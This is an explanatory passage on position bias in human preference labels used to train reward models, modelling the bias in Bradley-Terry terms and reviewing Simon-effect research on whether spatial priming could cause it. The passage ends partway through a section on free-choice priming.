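# Left-right position bias in human preference labels for reward models, and whether the Simon effect explains it

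## How preference labels are collected, and what position means in them

Companies that build AI chatbots show people two responses to the same prompt and ask them to pick the better one. Each recorded choice is a preference label. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, on many thousands of these labels to predict which responses people prefer, and they use its scores to train the chatbot. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

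People who compare two things on a screen sometimes show position bias, favouring one position regardless of what appears there. If labelers favour the response on the left, or the one they read last, some of their labels reflect the screen layout rather than the quality of the text. One candidate explanation is the Simon effect, a finding from experimental psychology that people respond faster and more accurately when a stimulus appears on the same side as the correct response, even though its location is irrelevant to the task.

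The remaining questions are whether the Simon effect or something else causes position bias in preference labels, and how that bias, whatever its cause, affects a reward model. No published study appears to test the Simon explanation directly on preference labelling. Any answer about the cause therefore has to rest on comparing the laboratory task with the labelling task, and on counts of how often labelers choose each position.

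### One comparison, from prompt to label

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes in unusual detail how the AI company Anthropic collected preference labels in its early work. A crowdworker writes a message to the model, and the interface shows two replies, A and B, which may come from one model or from two. The worker picks the more helpful and honest reply, then continues the conversation from it by writing the next message. A typical conversation gives about four comparisons.

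The worker shows which reply is better, and by how much, by pressing one of a row of buttons that runs from a strong preference for A to a strong preference for B. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes an eight-point scale, which has no middle button for a tie. Anthropic told workers who found the replies equally good or bad to press a button near the middle, "the small A or small B". The researchers later dropped every comparison with the weakest available preference and reduced the rest to binary labels that ignored strength.

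Anthropic also ran a second version of the task, in which workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply. A worker who habitually clicked A would make the replies in A look better in the first task and worse in the second, so a bias towards clicking one side can produce labels that favour the other.

*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the public website of the same name, which ranks chatbots by popular vote. Users type any prompt they like and compare the answers of two anonymous models side by side. If they cannot decide, they may press "tie" or "both are bad". *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes an NVIDIA dataset whose annotators chose among six options, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", or declared both responses invalid. The researchers left out an "equally good"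 option to discourage annotators from avoiding a choice, and instructed them to break ties by preferring the shorter answer.

The tie button matters for position bias because, without it, an annotator who sees no difference between two responses has little besides position on which to base a choice. Close calls are probably common. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report that their labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, a rate the researchers considered high. Bai and colleagues found only about 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowdworkers.

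InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the researchers split each ranking into all its possible pairs, which gives six pairs for four responses and thirty-six for nine. In such a design, position means a response's place among several. The rest of the argument depends on the simpler case of two places.

### From labels to a reward model

To turn choices into scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Each response has an underlying quality score. Write Δ for the quality gap, the score of the first response minus the score of the second. Then

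P(first beats second) = σ(Δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The logistic function σ converts log-odds into a probability. If labelers prefer the first response three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1, the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 75%. A gap of zero means a probability of 50%, and a negative gap means that the second response is better.

Nobody observes these scores, so the reward model has to estimate them. For each label, training proceeds as follows. The model assigns one number, r, to the response that the labeler chose and another to the response that the labeler rejected. The difference between the two numbers is the model's estimate of the log-odds, and σ turns it into the probability that the model gives to the choice the labeler actually made. The loss for that label is the negative logarithm of this probability:

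loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

If the model scores the chosen response 1.1 higher than the rejected one, the loss is about 0.29. If it scores the chosen response 1.1 lower, the loss is about 1.39. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over the whole dataset. The loss depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. This allowed Ouyang and colleagues to shift their scores so that answers written by their own labelers averaged zero.

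The formula fits real labels rather well. Bai and colleagues measured how often their models agreed with the crowdworker's choice at each size of score difference, and compared the result with the logistic curve. Models trained on helpfulness data alone followed the curve closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident. A good fit does not rule out position bias, because the check pools all the labels at a given score difference, wherever the better response appeared on the screen.

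### Adding position to the formula

Position enters as one more term:

P(labeler chooses first) = σ(Δ + b).

Here b is the position effect, a constant in the same log-odds units as Δ. It is zero for an unbiased judge, positive for a judge who favours the first response and negative for one who favours the second.

Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, traces the idea to work by Davidson and Beaver in 1977 and gives the standard examples, home advantage in sport and the white pieces in chess. Glickman adds α/2 to a player's log-odds for playing White and subtracts it for playing Black, so b corresponds to α/2, and swapping colours moves the log-odds by 2b. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the first item's merit by a fixed factor,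 which is e^b in the present notation. A b of 0.2 therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the first response by about 1.22.

With an illustrative b of 0.2, labelers choose response X with probability σ(Δ + 0.2) when it comes first and σ(Δ − 0.2) when it comes second, where Δ is now X's lead over the other response.

| X's lead in quality (Δ) | Chance of choosing X, no bias | X comes first | X comes second |
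| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50.0% | 55.0% | 45.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 96.1% | 94.3% |

The same bias makes a difference of ten percentage points when the two responses are equally good and less than two when one is far better. The ten-point figure in the top row is the net slot preference, D, which is the share of choices for one slot minus the share for the other when quality is equal. It is calculated from b as D = 2σ(b) − 1.

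A single constant b is a simplification. Glickman suspects that strong chess players gain more from playing White than weak ones do, and proposes a model in which the order effect grows with the players' average strength. The chess records that motivated this part of the model were inconclusive. Labelers may similarly differ in their position bias. If half a team favors the left response and half favors the right by the same amount, an overall count will show no bias, even though every member has one.

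The share of choices that go to the first response is not a direct measure of b either. If better responses come second more often, that share will fall below half even when the judges have no bias. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions for separating position bias from response quality when the judges are AI systems. It uses the formula above with a separate b for each judge, and the order of responses must vary enough in the data. The simplest sufficient design shows the same pair in both orders. The data must also record the order in which each pair appeared. The paper's companion model of *human* judgments does not include b.

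### Side, reading order, name and button

So far "first" has gone without a definition. On an ordinary side-by-side screen in English, the response on the left is also the one that most people read first, it usually carries the name A or 1, and the button that selects it usually sits to the left of the other button. These are four separate facts about a response:

- **Side:** whether the text stands on the left or the right of the screen.
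- **Reading order:** whether the labeler reads it before or after its rival.
- **Name:** whether the interface calls it A or B, Response 1 or Response 2.
- **Button or key:** where the labeler has to click or press in order to choose it.

When all four go together, any of them could produce a surplus of choices for A. It matters which one does, because the Simon effect concerns sides: the side where something appears and the side where the person responds. A habit of favouring the response read most recently does not depend on left and right, so it would persist if one response were placed above the other. So would a preference for the letter A. Readers of Arabic or Hebrew may well read the right-hand column first, which would change the reading order while each response stayed on the same side of the screen.

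Some studies do report sides. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertisements inside chatbot answers, twelve students and researchers compared pairs of responses by choosing Version A, Version B or Tie, and the left-right order of each pair was random. Randomising the order prevents a side bias from systematically favouring either kind of advertisement, but it does not separate the effect of side from the effect of name. If Version A is always on the left, the data cannot distinguish a preference for A from a preference for the left.

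*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) comes closer to separating them, though its purpose was different. Its annotators read two tutoring dialogues on one slide, again in random left-right order, then judged them on four separate slides, one each for conciseness, engagement, empathy and scaffolding (support that helps a learner reach the answer). The middle option was "Both are Equal." The annotators therefore read and responded at different moments, whereas in most labelling interfaces the texts are still in view when the labeller clicks.

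Published preference data more often identify responses by name or number alone. Wang and colleagues, for instance, report counts for Response 1 and Response 2, not for left and right. Here, *slot* means a response's labelled place (first or second, A or B), wherever it appears on the screen, and *side* means physical left or right only. Slot data can show that annotators favour Response 2, but not that they favour the right-hand side unless someone also documents the layout. Lambert remarks that the influence of subtle interface changes on users is not well studied, and missing layout details are one reason it is hard to study afterwards.

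### What the stored pair leaves out

Preference datasets often omit even the slot in which each response appeared. The usual format for training a reward model has three fields: the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response. If one labeler sees a good answer in slot A and a poor one in slot B and clicks A, and another sees the same two answers in the opposite order and clicks B, both choices produce the same row. Unless the developers add a field for the slot, nobody who receives the file can work out how often people clicked A or estimate b.

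Training doesn't require the slot, which probably explains why developers leave it out. The sample code in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the textbook that includes Lambert's chapter, computes the loss from only the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. A scalar reward model, the common kind that scores one response at a time, has no input for the slot. But its training labels may still carry the effects of b, and how those effects change the fitted scores is a separate problem.

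NVIDIA's dataset is an exception. Its preference scale runs from −3 to 3, where negative numbers favor Response 1 and positive numbers favor Response 2, so the sign shows which slot the preferred response was in. Wang and colleagues could therefore count the choices for each response, and they report a slight preference for Response 2.

Filtering may also make a count of the labels understate how strongly position influenced the annotators. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair, then excluded from training the 22% of pairs whose average rounded to zero and another tenth on which annotators disagreed too widely. Anthropic's researchers, as noted above, dropped the weakest preferences. These are sensible ways to reduce noise, but they tend to remove the close pairs, where the table above shows that b has the most effect. Wang and colleagues avoided part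 of this problem by counting before they removed the pairs with an average of zero. Averaging reduces the errors that annotators make independently, but if they all see a pair in the same order, it does not reduce a lean they share.

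## What the Simon effect is and how it arises

Experiments on the Simon effect record the side and speed of each response. Most preference datasets omit the side. The effect is named after J. Richard Simon, a psychologist at the University of Iowa who described it in the 1960s. *The neurocognitive underpinnings of the Simon effect* (Cespón, Hommel and colleagues, 2020) describes the task that produces the effect as a popular tool for studying attention, cognitive control and response preparation.

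### The task, trial by trial

A person sits in front of a screen with one finger on a left key and another on a right key. The instructions assign a colour to each key, say red to the left and green to the right. Each trial then runs as follows:

1. A small cross appears in the middle of the screen, and the person looks at it.
2. About half a second later, a red or green dot appears to the left or right of the cross. Its colour and its side vary at random.
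3. The person presses a key as quickly as possible while trying not to make mistakes. The computer records which key it was and how many milliseconds (ms) have passed since the dot appeared.
4. If the response was wrong or very slow, an error message follows. Then the next trial begins.

If the left key is the correct response to a red dot, a trial is congruent when the red dot appears on the left and incongruent when it appears on the right. Usually half the trials are of each kind, and the dot's position gives no clue to the correct key. People still perform better on congruent trials, and this advantage is called the Simon effect. Researchers usually measure it as the difference in average reaction time between the two kinds of trial. Because there are only two keys, an error on an incongruent trial is always a press on the side where the dot appeared.

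Several laboratory tasks set a relevant feature against an irrelevant one. In the best known, the Stroop task, people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour, so the conflict is between two features of the stimulus. In the Simon task, the conflict is between the location of the stimulus and the hand that responds, as Smith and Ulrich (2023) note in *The neutral condition in conflict tasks*. A dot in the centre of the screen can serve as a neutral trial because it favours neither hand.

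### How large the effect is

In 1967, Simon and Rudell published what most researchers treat as the first demonstration of the Simon effect. Their listeners heard the word "left" or "right" in one ear and pressed the key that the word named. They took longer when the word reached the ear opposite the correct key, although the ear had no bearing on the answer. Simon later attributed this to a "natural" tendency to react toward the source of stimulation. In *On the temporal dynamics of spatial stimulus-response transfer*, Ivanoff, Blagdon and colleagues (2014) quote this phrase as the original account of the effect.

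In *The effect of an irrelevant directional cue on choice reaction time*, Simon, Acosta and colleagues (1976) replaced the words with tones. Students pressed a red key for one pitch and a green key for the other, and the tone came through the left earphone, the right earphone or both. In a group of eight whose key colours never changed, the average response took 409 ms when the tone came through both earphones. It was 31 ms faster (378 ms) when tone and key were on the same side and 31 ms slower (440 ms) when they were on opposite sides.

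That symmetry does not seem to be general. In two further groups, where the colours of the keys changed from trial to trial, the mismatch slowed responses by 25 and 31 ms, while the match sped them up by only 11 and 6 ms. With eight people in each group, those speedups could not be distinguished from chance. Smith and Ulrich searched the literature on conflict tasks and found the same asymmetry on average, with the neutral condition closer to the congruent condition than to the incongruent one.

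Simon and colleagues reported a typical effect of about 60 ms in their laboratory. Newer experiments with coloured shapes on a screen tend to find a smaller effect. Heuer and Wühr (2026) ran three such experiments in *Response Preparation and the Simon Effect*, also varying how well people could prepare a response in advance. *Polarity correspondence effect between loudness and lateralized response set*, a study with tones, found an effect of intermediate size.

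| Experiment | Congruent | Incongruent | Simon effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simon and colleagues, tones, fixed keys | 378 ms | 440 ms | 62 ms |
| *Polarity correspondence effect*, tones | 346 ms | 382 ms | 36 ms |
| Heuer and Wühr, coloured squares, first experiment | 401 ms | 423 ms | 22 ms |
| Heuer and Wühr, coloured squares, second experiment | 398 ms | 423 ms | 25 ms |
| Heuer and Wühr, correct key announced in advance | 283 ms | 291 ms | 8 ms |

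*When meaning doesn't matter, but location does* reports a larger Simon effect when the sound came from near the responding hand (73 ms) than when it came from farther away (46 ms).

The effect on errors is also modest. In Heuer and Wühr's first experiment, one key was correct three times as often as the other. The error rate was 1.9 percentage points higher on incongruent trials than on congruent ones when the frequent key was correct, and 4.4 points higher when the rare key was correct. When the correct key was announced in advance, the difference was 0.8 points for both keys.

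### Two routes to a key

Most explanations of the Simon effect use a dual-route account, which Hübner and Töbel (2019) describe in *Conflict resolution in the Eriksen flanker task*. In an incongruent trial, for example, a red dot appears on the right, but red calls for the left key.

1. The location of the dot activates the response on the same side, here the right key. This is the automatic route. It operates without any instruction, and knowing that location is irrelevant does not switch it off.
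2. The colour of the dot activates the response that the instructions assign to it, here the left key. This is the controlled route, and it depends on a rule that the person learned a few minutes ago.
3. The two activations meet at response selection, the stage at which the person settles on a key. The right key has a head start, so the left key needs longer to win. Occasionally the right key wins, and the person makes an error.

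When the red dot appears on the left instead, both routes activate the left key, and the response comes sooner because location acts early. Hubner and Mishra (2016) describe the activation from location as faster than that from the relevant feature, or at least stronger at first.

Evidence that the routes meet at response selection, rather than at an earlier stage of seeing or hearing, goes back to the 1976 paper. Simon and colleagues tested whether the side a tone comes from slows how quickly people hear its pitch. They used small lights to show which key was red and which was green, and for some groups they switched the lights on only after the tone had begun. Those listeners could work out the pitch before they could choose a key. If the side of the tone interfered with hearing, the effect should have survived the delay. The groups were small, but the effect dropped substantially, from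 37 ms when the lights and tone came on together to between 3 and 10 ms at delays of 150 ms or more. None of the remaining differences was statistically reliable.

Dolk, Hommel and colleagues (2013) note that the Simon effect usually disappears when a person has only one key and either presses it or does nothing. It returns if a second person sits alongside and operates the other key. The location of a stimulus therefore seems to matter only when there are alternative responses for it to favour.

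Simon and colleagues explained the effect with an idea borrowed from computing. In their model, each key has a list of the stimuli that belong to it, and the person searches the lists for the stimulus that appeared. A stimulus on the left makes the person search the left key's list first, which saves time if the stimulus is on that list and adds time if it isn't. Most current models replace the search with a gradual build-up of activation.

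The diffusion model for conflict tasks is one of these. Evidence accumulates from zero until it reaches an upper threshold, at which the person presses the correct key, or a lower one, at which the person presses the wrong key. Ellinghaus, Liepelt and colleagues (2024), in *Conflict Processing Is Unaffected by Stimulus Duration Across Multiple Visual Tasks*, fitted a version in which the expected evidence after t milliseconds of accumulation is

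E(t) = μt ± h · (t/τ) · e^(1 − t/τ).

The term μt is the controlled route, which adds evidence for the correct key at a steady rate μ. The rest is the automatic route, a pulse that rises to a height h after τ milliseconds and then fades. The pulse is positive on congruent trials and negative on incongruent ones. Random noise added to E(t) explains why the same display can produce a fast response, a slow one or an error. Seeing the stimulus and moving the finger add roughly 350 ms.

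In the standard task, the average estimates of τ ranged from 64 to 92 ms. Even at 92 ms, by the formula, the pulse falls to about 6% of its peak height after half a second of accumulation, so the influence of location is early and brief.

### How the effect changes with response time

An average over all trials hides this time course. A delta plot shows the size of the effect separately for fast and slow responses. To draw one, the researcher sorts the correct responses from fastest to slowest, with separate lists for congruent and incongruent trials, and compares the lists at matching points, such as the time by which each has reached 10%, 30% or 50% of its responses. The numbers below are invented.

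| Point in the sorted list | Congruent | Incongruent | Simon effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% (fast) | 320 ms | 356 ms | 36 ms |
| 30% | 360 ms | 390 ms | 30 ms |
| 50% | 400 ms | 424 ms | 24 ms |
| 70% | 450 ms | 466 ms | 16 ms |
| 90% (slow) | 540 ms | 546 ms | 6 ms |

Each row becomes a point on the plot. The middle row, for instance, has reaction times of 400 and 424 ms, so its point shows an effect of 24 ms, the difference between them, at a reaction time of 412 ms, their average. The line joining the points slopes downwards.

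When stimuli and keys lie on a left-right line, the effect in the standard visual Simon task usually shrinks as responses get slower, giving a downward slope. This is unusual, because in most conflict tasks, including the Stroop task, the effect grows. The decline is often slight. Ellinghaus and colleagues ran the standard task on two groups of about eighty people, and in both the average slope was only about a fifth to a quarter of a standard deviation below zero.

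A falling delta plot means that incongruent times are less spread out than congruent times. In the invented table, congruent times run from 320 to 540 ms, a spread of 220 ms, and incongruent times run from 356 to 546 ms, a spread of 190 ms. Ivanoff and colleagues repeat this point from earlier critics and add that a delta plot of reaction times leaves out errors. The slope constrains theories about what happens during a trial but doesn't measure it directly.

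### Decay or suppression

Researchers disagree about what removes the influence of location. Hommel argued that the activation decays by itself, while Ridderinkhof, building on a proposal by De Jong, argued that the person actively suppresses it. Suppression takes time to build up, so it has its strongest effect on slow responses.

Slow responses sometimes show a reversed effect, with incongruent trials faster than congruent ones. This is evidence for suppression, because decay can reduce an activation to zero but not below it. Hübner and Töbel produced such reversals in the flanker task, in which people identify a central letter and ignore the letters beside it, by showing the irrelevant letters before the central one. In a separate experiment with the Simon task, they varied the proportion of congruent trials, and the delta plot sloped downwards only when that proportion was low. Decay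 alone should not depend on how often location is misleading. Hübner and Töbel conclude that people suppress irrelevant activation and adjust the suppression to the task.

Suppression has a problem of its own, because switching off the influence of location leaves a delta plot that is flat or rising rather than falling. Heuer, Seegelke and Wühr (2023), in *Staggered Onsets of Processing Relevant and Irrelevant Stimulus Features Produce Different Dynamics*, explain this with a foot race. If one runner gains an early lead and both then run at the same speed, the leader still finishes first. As an invented example, suppose a response needs 100 units of evidence and the controlled route supplies half a unit per millisecond. Location adds 10 units on congruent trials or removes 10 on incongruent ones, and then has no further influence. The controlled route must supply 90 or 110 units, which takes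 180 or 220 ms, so the effect is 40 ms. A more cautious person who waits for 150 units takes 280 or 320 ms, and the effect is still 40 ms. If the threshold stays at 100 units but the controlled route slows to a quarter of a unit per millisecond, the times become 360 and 440 ms and the effect doubles to 80 ms.

In the diffusion model, location pushes towards the key on its own side while the pulse rises. As the pulse falls, the evidence location contributed declines and that key loses its lead. Heuer and colleagues thought it implausible that an influence would change direction within a single rapid decision. They preferred to assume that location starts to act before colour does, by an interval that varies from trial to trial. When colour starts to act late, the response is slow and the activation from location has already partly faded, so slow responses show a smaller effect.

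Heuer and Wühr have since changed their minds. Their 2026 model lets the influence of location reverse briefly, because models with this feature fitted the data better. This still doesn't settle whether the pulse fades through decay or suppression. Ellinghaus and colleagues name both as possible reasons, and the formula is the same for either.

### When a separate object carries the location

In the standard task, a single object has both the colour and the irrelevant location. The accessory Simon task separates them by showing the target in the centre and a second stimulus, which the person should ignore, to its left or right.

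Ellinghaus and colleagues compared the standard and accessory versions of the Simon task in an online experiment with eighty participants, who pressed a left or right key to identify a letter as S or H. In the standard blocks, the letter appeared on one side. In the accessory blocks, it stayed in the centre and a copy appeared on one side, so the copy could interfere only through its location. As responses slowed, the standard effect shrank slightly, as it usually does, while the accessory effect grew. The statistical evidence was clearer for the growth than for the decline.

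In the fitted model, the difference comes from the timing of the pulse, which peaked after about 75 to 92 ms in the standard blocks and after about 145 to 178 ms in the accessory blocks. By the time a slow response comes, an early pulse has mostly faded, while a late one still has an effect. Even the late pulse fades soon afterwards. With τ at 178 ms, the formula leaves 46% of its peak strength after half a second, but only about 0.5% after a second and a half.

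The experiment mainly tested whether an irrelevant stimulus keeps influencing the decision for as long as it stays on the screen. This is an assumption of some older models, and it matters for any task with a lasting display, including preference labelling. The letters vanished after 150 ms on half the trials and remained until the person responded on the other half. If a visible distractor keeps influencing the decision, the delta plot should rise more steeply with the longer display. Display time made no measurable difference in the accessory task but did in the standard task, in the direction the older models predict. That difference did not reappear in a second experiment with 81 people, and two earlier studies had not found it either. Ellinghaus and colleagues treat it as an anomaly and conclude that the influence is temporary.

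A third experiment replaced the actual location with the printed words for "left" and "right", and participants responded to the colour of the print. Here too the effect grew with reaction time, the pulse peaked later still, at about 215 to 231 ms, and display time did not matter. All these trials ended within a second and a half, so the experiments tested only quick decisions, not choices that take half a minute.

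### Preparing one response

People often expect one answer more than the other, and Heuer and Wühr studied how this affects the Simon effect. They used four equally common colours and assigned three to one key and the fourth to the other, so the first key was correct on 75% of trials. The Simon effect was about twice as large for the more frequent key (30 vs. 14 ms in the first experiment and 34 vs. 15 ms in the second).

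One possible explanation is that people prepare the frequent response before the stimulus appears. Another is that preparing a hand also draws visual attention to the same side of the screen. A third is that people learn that the stimulus's location is a good guide to the correct key on one side and a poor guide on the other, because one key is correct more often.

The second experiment tested the role of attention by moving the monitor from 50 to 150 cm away. Attention that spreads from a hand to the space around it should weaken over that distance, but the difference between the keys hardly changed. In the third experiment, the word for "left" or "right" appeared before each stimulus and always named the correct key. This let people prepare both responses equally well, while the relation between location and key frequency stayed the same. The Simon effects fell to 11 and 5 ms, and the difference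 between them was no longer statistically reliable, though the evidence that it had vanished was weak. Preparation explains this pattern best. A small Simon effect remained even when people knew the correct key before the stimulus appeared.

A version of the preparation account in which a prepared response merely starts closer to its threshold reproduced the average reaction times well but got the delta plots wrong. In the data, the effect tended to grow with reaction time for the frequent key and shrink for the rare one. Heuer and Wühr therefore added "shielding", which makes the influence of location on a prepared response weaker at first but slower to fade. This version fitted both experiments considerably better, but they added shielding after seeing the mismatch, so it still needs to be tested on new data.

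Preparation also affects accuracy, independently of where the stimulus appears. In the second experiment, people made errors on 0.7% of trials when the frequent key was correct and on 6.1% when the rare key was correct. They were biased towards the frequent key because they expected to need it.

### Crossed instructions and contrary practice

Instructions can reverse the Simon effect, so the automatic route is not a fixed reflex. Hedge and Marsh showed this reversal in 1975 with participants who responded to red and green lights by pressing red and green keys. When participants had to press the key of the *same* colour as the light, they showed the usual Simon effect. When they had to press the key of the *other* colour, the effect reversed, and they were faster when the light and the correct key were on opposite sides. A common interpretation is that people who apply an "opposite" rule to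 colour also apply it, without meaning to, to location.

Hommel obtained another reversal in 1993 by describing the response differently. Pressing a key switched on a light on the opposite side. People who thought of their task as pressing keys were faster when the stimulus was on the same side as the key, while those who thought of it as switching on lights were faster when it was on the same side as the light, although both groups made the same movements. Whether a response counts as left or right therefore depends partly on the person's goal.

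Yamaguchi (2025), in *Action Field Theory*, cites both studies to argue that the effect is not strictly automatic. A theory of the effect has to allow for what Yamaguchi sees as a paradox, that the interference depends on what people intend to do but they cannot get rid of it at will.

Practice can also weaken or reverse the effect. In a spatial incompatibility task, people respond to a stimulus's location by pressing the key on the opposite side. Ivanoff and colleagues review studies in which people did this task before the Simon task. In one, by Proctor and Lu, about 1,800 practice trials reversed the Simon effect. In another, by Tagliabue and colleagues, 72 trials were enough to eliminate it. Practice at pressing the key on the same side as the stimulus made little difference. Proctor and Lu measured an effect of 21 ms with or without it, and Tagliabue and colleagues measured 26.5 to 35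 ms with it and 38.5 ms without. The influence of incompatible practice can last for days and carry over to new stimuli.

One explanation is that practice overwrites the link between a location and the key on the same side. Tagliabue and colleagues proposed instead that the old link stays intact and practice adds a third, slower route from a location to the opposite key. If the old link survives, the original tendency should still appear in very fast responses. To test this, Ivanoff and colleagues alternated the two tasks and signalled when people should respond, at varying intervals after the stimulus, to control how much time they had for each decision. People still tended to respond towards the stimulus, and the opposite tendency they had learned only partly masked this.

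## Whether the Simon effect predicts a bias in preference labels

Pressing a key for a red dot and labeling the better of two responses are less alike than they seem, though both end in an action on the left or the right.

| | Simon task | Preference labelling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What appears in a trial | One stimulus, on the left or the right | Two responses, often one on each side |
| What location tells the person | Nothing about the correct key | Which button selects which response |
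| How sides map to keys | By an arbitrary rule, such as red for left | Usually the left button for the left response |
| Whether a correct answer exists | Yes, the instructions fix it | Often not, and people disagree |
| Time taken | About half a second | Seconds to minutes |
| What researchers record | The key and the reaction time, for congruent and incongruent trials | The chosen response, sometimes with the strength of the preference |

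Response times in the Simon task are short partly because of how the experiments are designed. Ellinghaus and colleagues told participants that they had been too slow if they took longer than 1.5 seconds. *The Simon Effect Asymmetry for Left- and Right-Dominant Persons* excludes responses slower than 900 ms or faster than 100 ms, which made up only 1% of the trials. The same rule would exclude nearly all preference labels as too slow.

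### Why the simple version fails

The Simon effect is a difference between congruent and incongruent trials, so it can be large without making anyone press one key more often than the other. Suppose a person does 400 trials, 100 for each combination of dot side and correct key, and makes errors on 1% of congruent trials and 3% of incongruent ones. The left key gets 99 + 97 correct presses and 1 + 3 mistaken ones, for a total of 200. If the error rate on incongruent trials rises to 30%, the left key still gets 200 presses, because the additional errors are all on the same side as the dot, which appears equally often on each side.

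A comparison screen also has text on both sides, whereas the standard Simon display has something on one side only. Miller and Franz tested the effect of a second stimulus in *Dissociation of Bimanual Responses With the Simon Effect*. In their study, 36 students pressed two keys at once, one with each hand, whenever an X appeared on either side of the screen, and did nothing if they saw only the letter o. The hand on the same side as the X pressed slightly sooner (382 vs. 386 ms) and harder. When an o appeared opposite the X, this advantage shrank but did not disappear. When an o appeared alone, neither hand showed any sign of an advantage.

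So the Simon effect persists when both sides of the screen are filled, as long as the sides differ in some way that matters to the task. In the experiment, one side held a target and the other a distractor. In a preference comparison, both responses are candidates, and before reading them the labeler has no reason to press one key rather than the other. If each response activates the key on its own side equally, the two activations cancel.

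The dominant hand can upset this balance. Miller and Franz found a larger advantage for stimuli on the right, which they thought might come from faster responses with the right hand, and *The Simon Effect Asymmetry* reports a similar pattern for most combinations of dominant side and limb. But a quicker hand would be quicker regardless of what was on the screen, so if it did bias preference labels, the Simon effect would not be needed to explain that bias.

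The hardest difference to get around is that location is irrelevant to the correct response in a Simon task but determines it in preference labelling. *Beyond a unitary Simon effect* describes a hypothetical robot that responds only to colour and therefore shows no Simon effect. Such a robot could not label preferences. Even if it judged perfectly which text was better, it could not select the correct button without using that text's location.

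Preference labelling therefore belongs with what Ivanoff and colleagues call spatial compatibility tasks, in which location is relevant to the response. People do these tasks faster and more accurately when they respond towards a stimulus than when they respond away from it. On an ordinary comparison screen, labelers always respond towards the text they prefer, so every choice is congruent and there are no incongruent trials for comparison. A badly designed screen that put the left-hand text's button on the right would slow labelers down and sometimes make them select the wrong text. But these errors should occur about equally in both directions, making the labels noisier without favouring a side.

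These points are enough to reject the idea that the Simon effect by itself makes labelers favour the left or the right, but a narrower hypothesis could still be true.

### An event on one side

Many chat interfaces print each reply as the model generates it. One reply may start earlier than the other or finish later, and an interface may highlight whichever one is under the pointer. Each of these is a sudden change on one side of the screen, like the appearance of the dot in a Simon task. The hypothesis is that such a change briefly activates the response on the same side. If the labeler is undecided and about to choose, that activation could determine which reply they pick.

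The formula for position bias needs a small change to express this. Let s be +1 when the event happens on the side of the first response, −1 when it happens on the side of the second, and 0 when there is no event, or when both sides change together. Then

P(labeler chooses first) = σ(Δ + c·s),

where c is the push from the event in log-odds. Unlike the position effect b, the push changes sign from one comparison to the next. If every comparison has an event, and a fraction q of the events fall on the side of the first response, the net slot preference is

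D = (2q − 1)(2σ(c) − 1).

With c at 0.2, D is ten percentage points if the event always happens on the side of the first response, four points if it does so 70% of the time, and zero if it is equally likely on either side. Because the direction of the bias depends on the side of the event, a dataset could contain a good deal of this kind of priming and show no surplus for either slot. Priming could produce a steady surplus for Response 2 only if the events tended to happen on that side.

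The bias should also depend on where the buttons are. *Response Requirements Shape the Spatial Coding of Location-Specific Adjustments to Conflict Frequency* compared a left-right version of the Simon task with a vertical one. Congruent trials were common at one location and rare at another, which changed the size of the Simon effect (31 vs. 8 ms in the vertical version). This change carried over to other locations. In the vertical version, it spread to locations in the same upper or lower half of the screen, but not to those that shared only the left or right side. People seem to encode an irrelevant location mainly along the dimension that separates their possible responses. An event on the left should therefore have little effect if the labeler chooses between an upper and a lower button.

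Crossing the buttons, so that the right-hand button selects the left-hand text and vice versa, gives a sharper prediction. An event on the left activates a leftward response, which now selects the text on the right, so the event should make the labeler less likely to choose the text beside it. This prediction may not hold if the labeler thinks of the action as "choosing the left text" and not as "pressing the right button". In Hommel's experiment with keys and lights, the direction of the Simon effect depended on that kind of description.

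Finally, the bias should be largest when the decision is both fast and close. A larger bias in close decisions would be only weak evidence for the Simon effect, since any constant shift in log-odds changes choices most when Δ is near zero. Finding a larger bias in fast decisions would be more informative, because the activation from location is brief.

One reply finishing after the other is a poor test of the Simon effect. Longer replies usually finish later, so labelers who more often choose the reply that finishes last may just like longer answers.

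A reply that appears first may also gain an advantage without priming a key. In *The temporal dynamics of task processing and choice*, Mittelstädt, Mackenzie and colleagues (2024) showed people a letter and a digit, one above the other, with the second arriving 50 or 300 ms after the first. On some trials, people could choose which of the two to classify. Their choices showed a bias related to which task came first and a tendency to repeat the previous task. The proposed mechanism is that an earlier stimulus gives its task a head start. This mechanism concerns which task a person chooses and does not depend on the left-right position of the stimuli or hands.

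### From a faster response to a different choice

The argument so far assumes that an influence that speeds up a response can also change which response a person chooses. Simon experiments cannot establish this, because each trial has a correct answer. Free-choice experiments come closer to establishing it. *Enhancing free choice masked priming via switch trials during repeated practice* defines free-choice tasks as those in which people choose between options they know to have the same outcome, so no response is correct. A labeler faced with two equally good texts and no tie button is in roughly the same position.

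Kiesel, Wagener and colleagues (2006) ran the clearest of these experiments in *Unconscious manipulation of free choice in humans*. Twenty volunteers pressed a left key when they saw the digit 4 and a right key when they saw a 6. When they saw a 0, they were to pick a key freely and at random, using both keys about equally often. Just before each digit, another 4 or 6, called the prime, flashed for 29 ms between two strings of random letters, which made it very hard to see. On free-choice trials, people pressed the key assigned to the prime 54.5% of the time.

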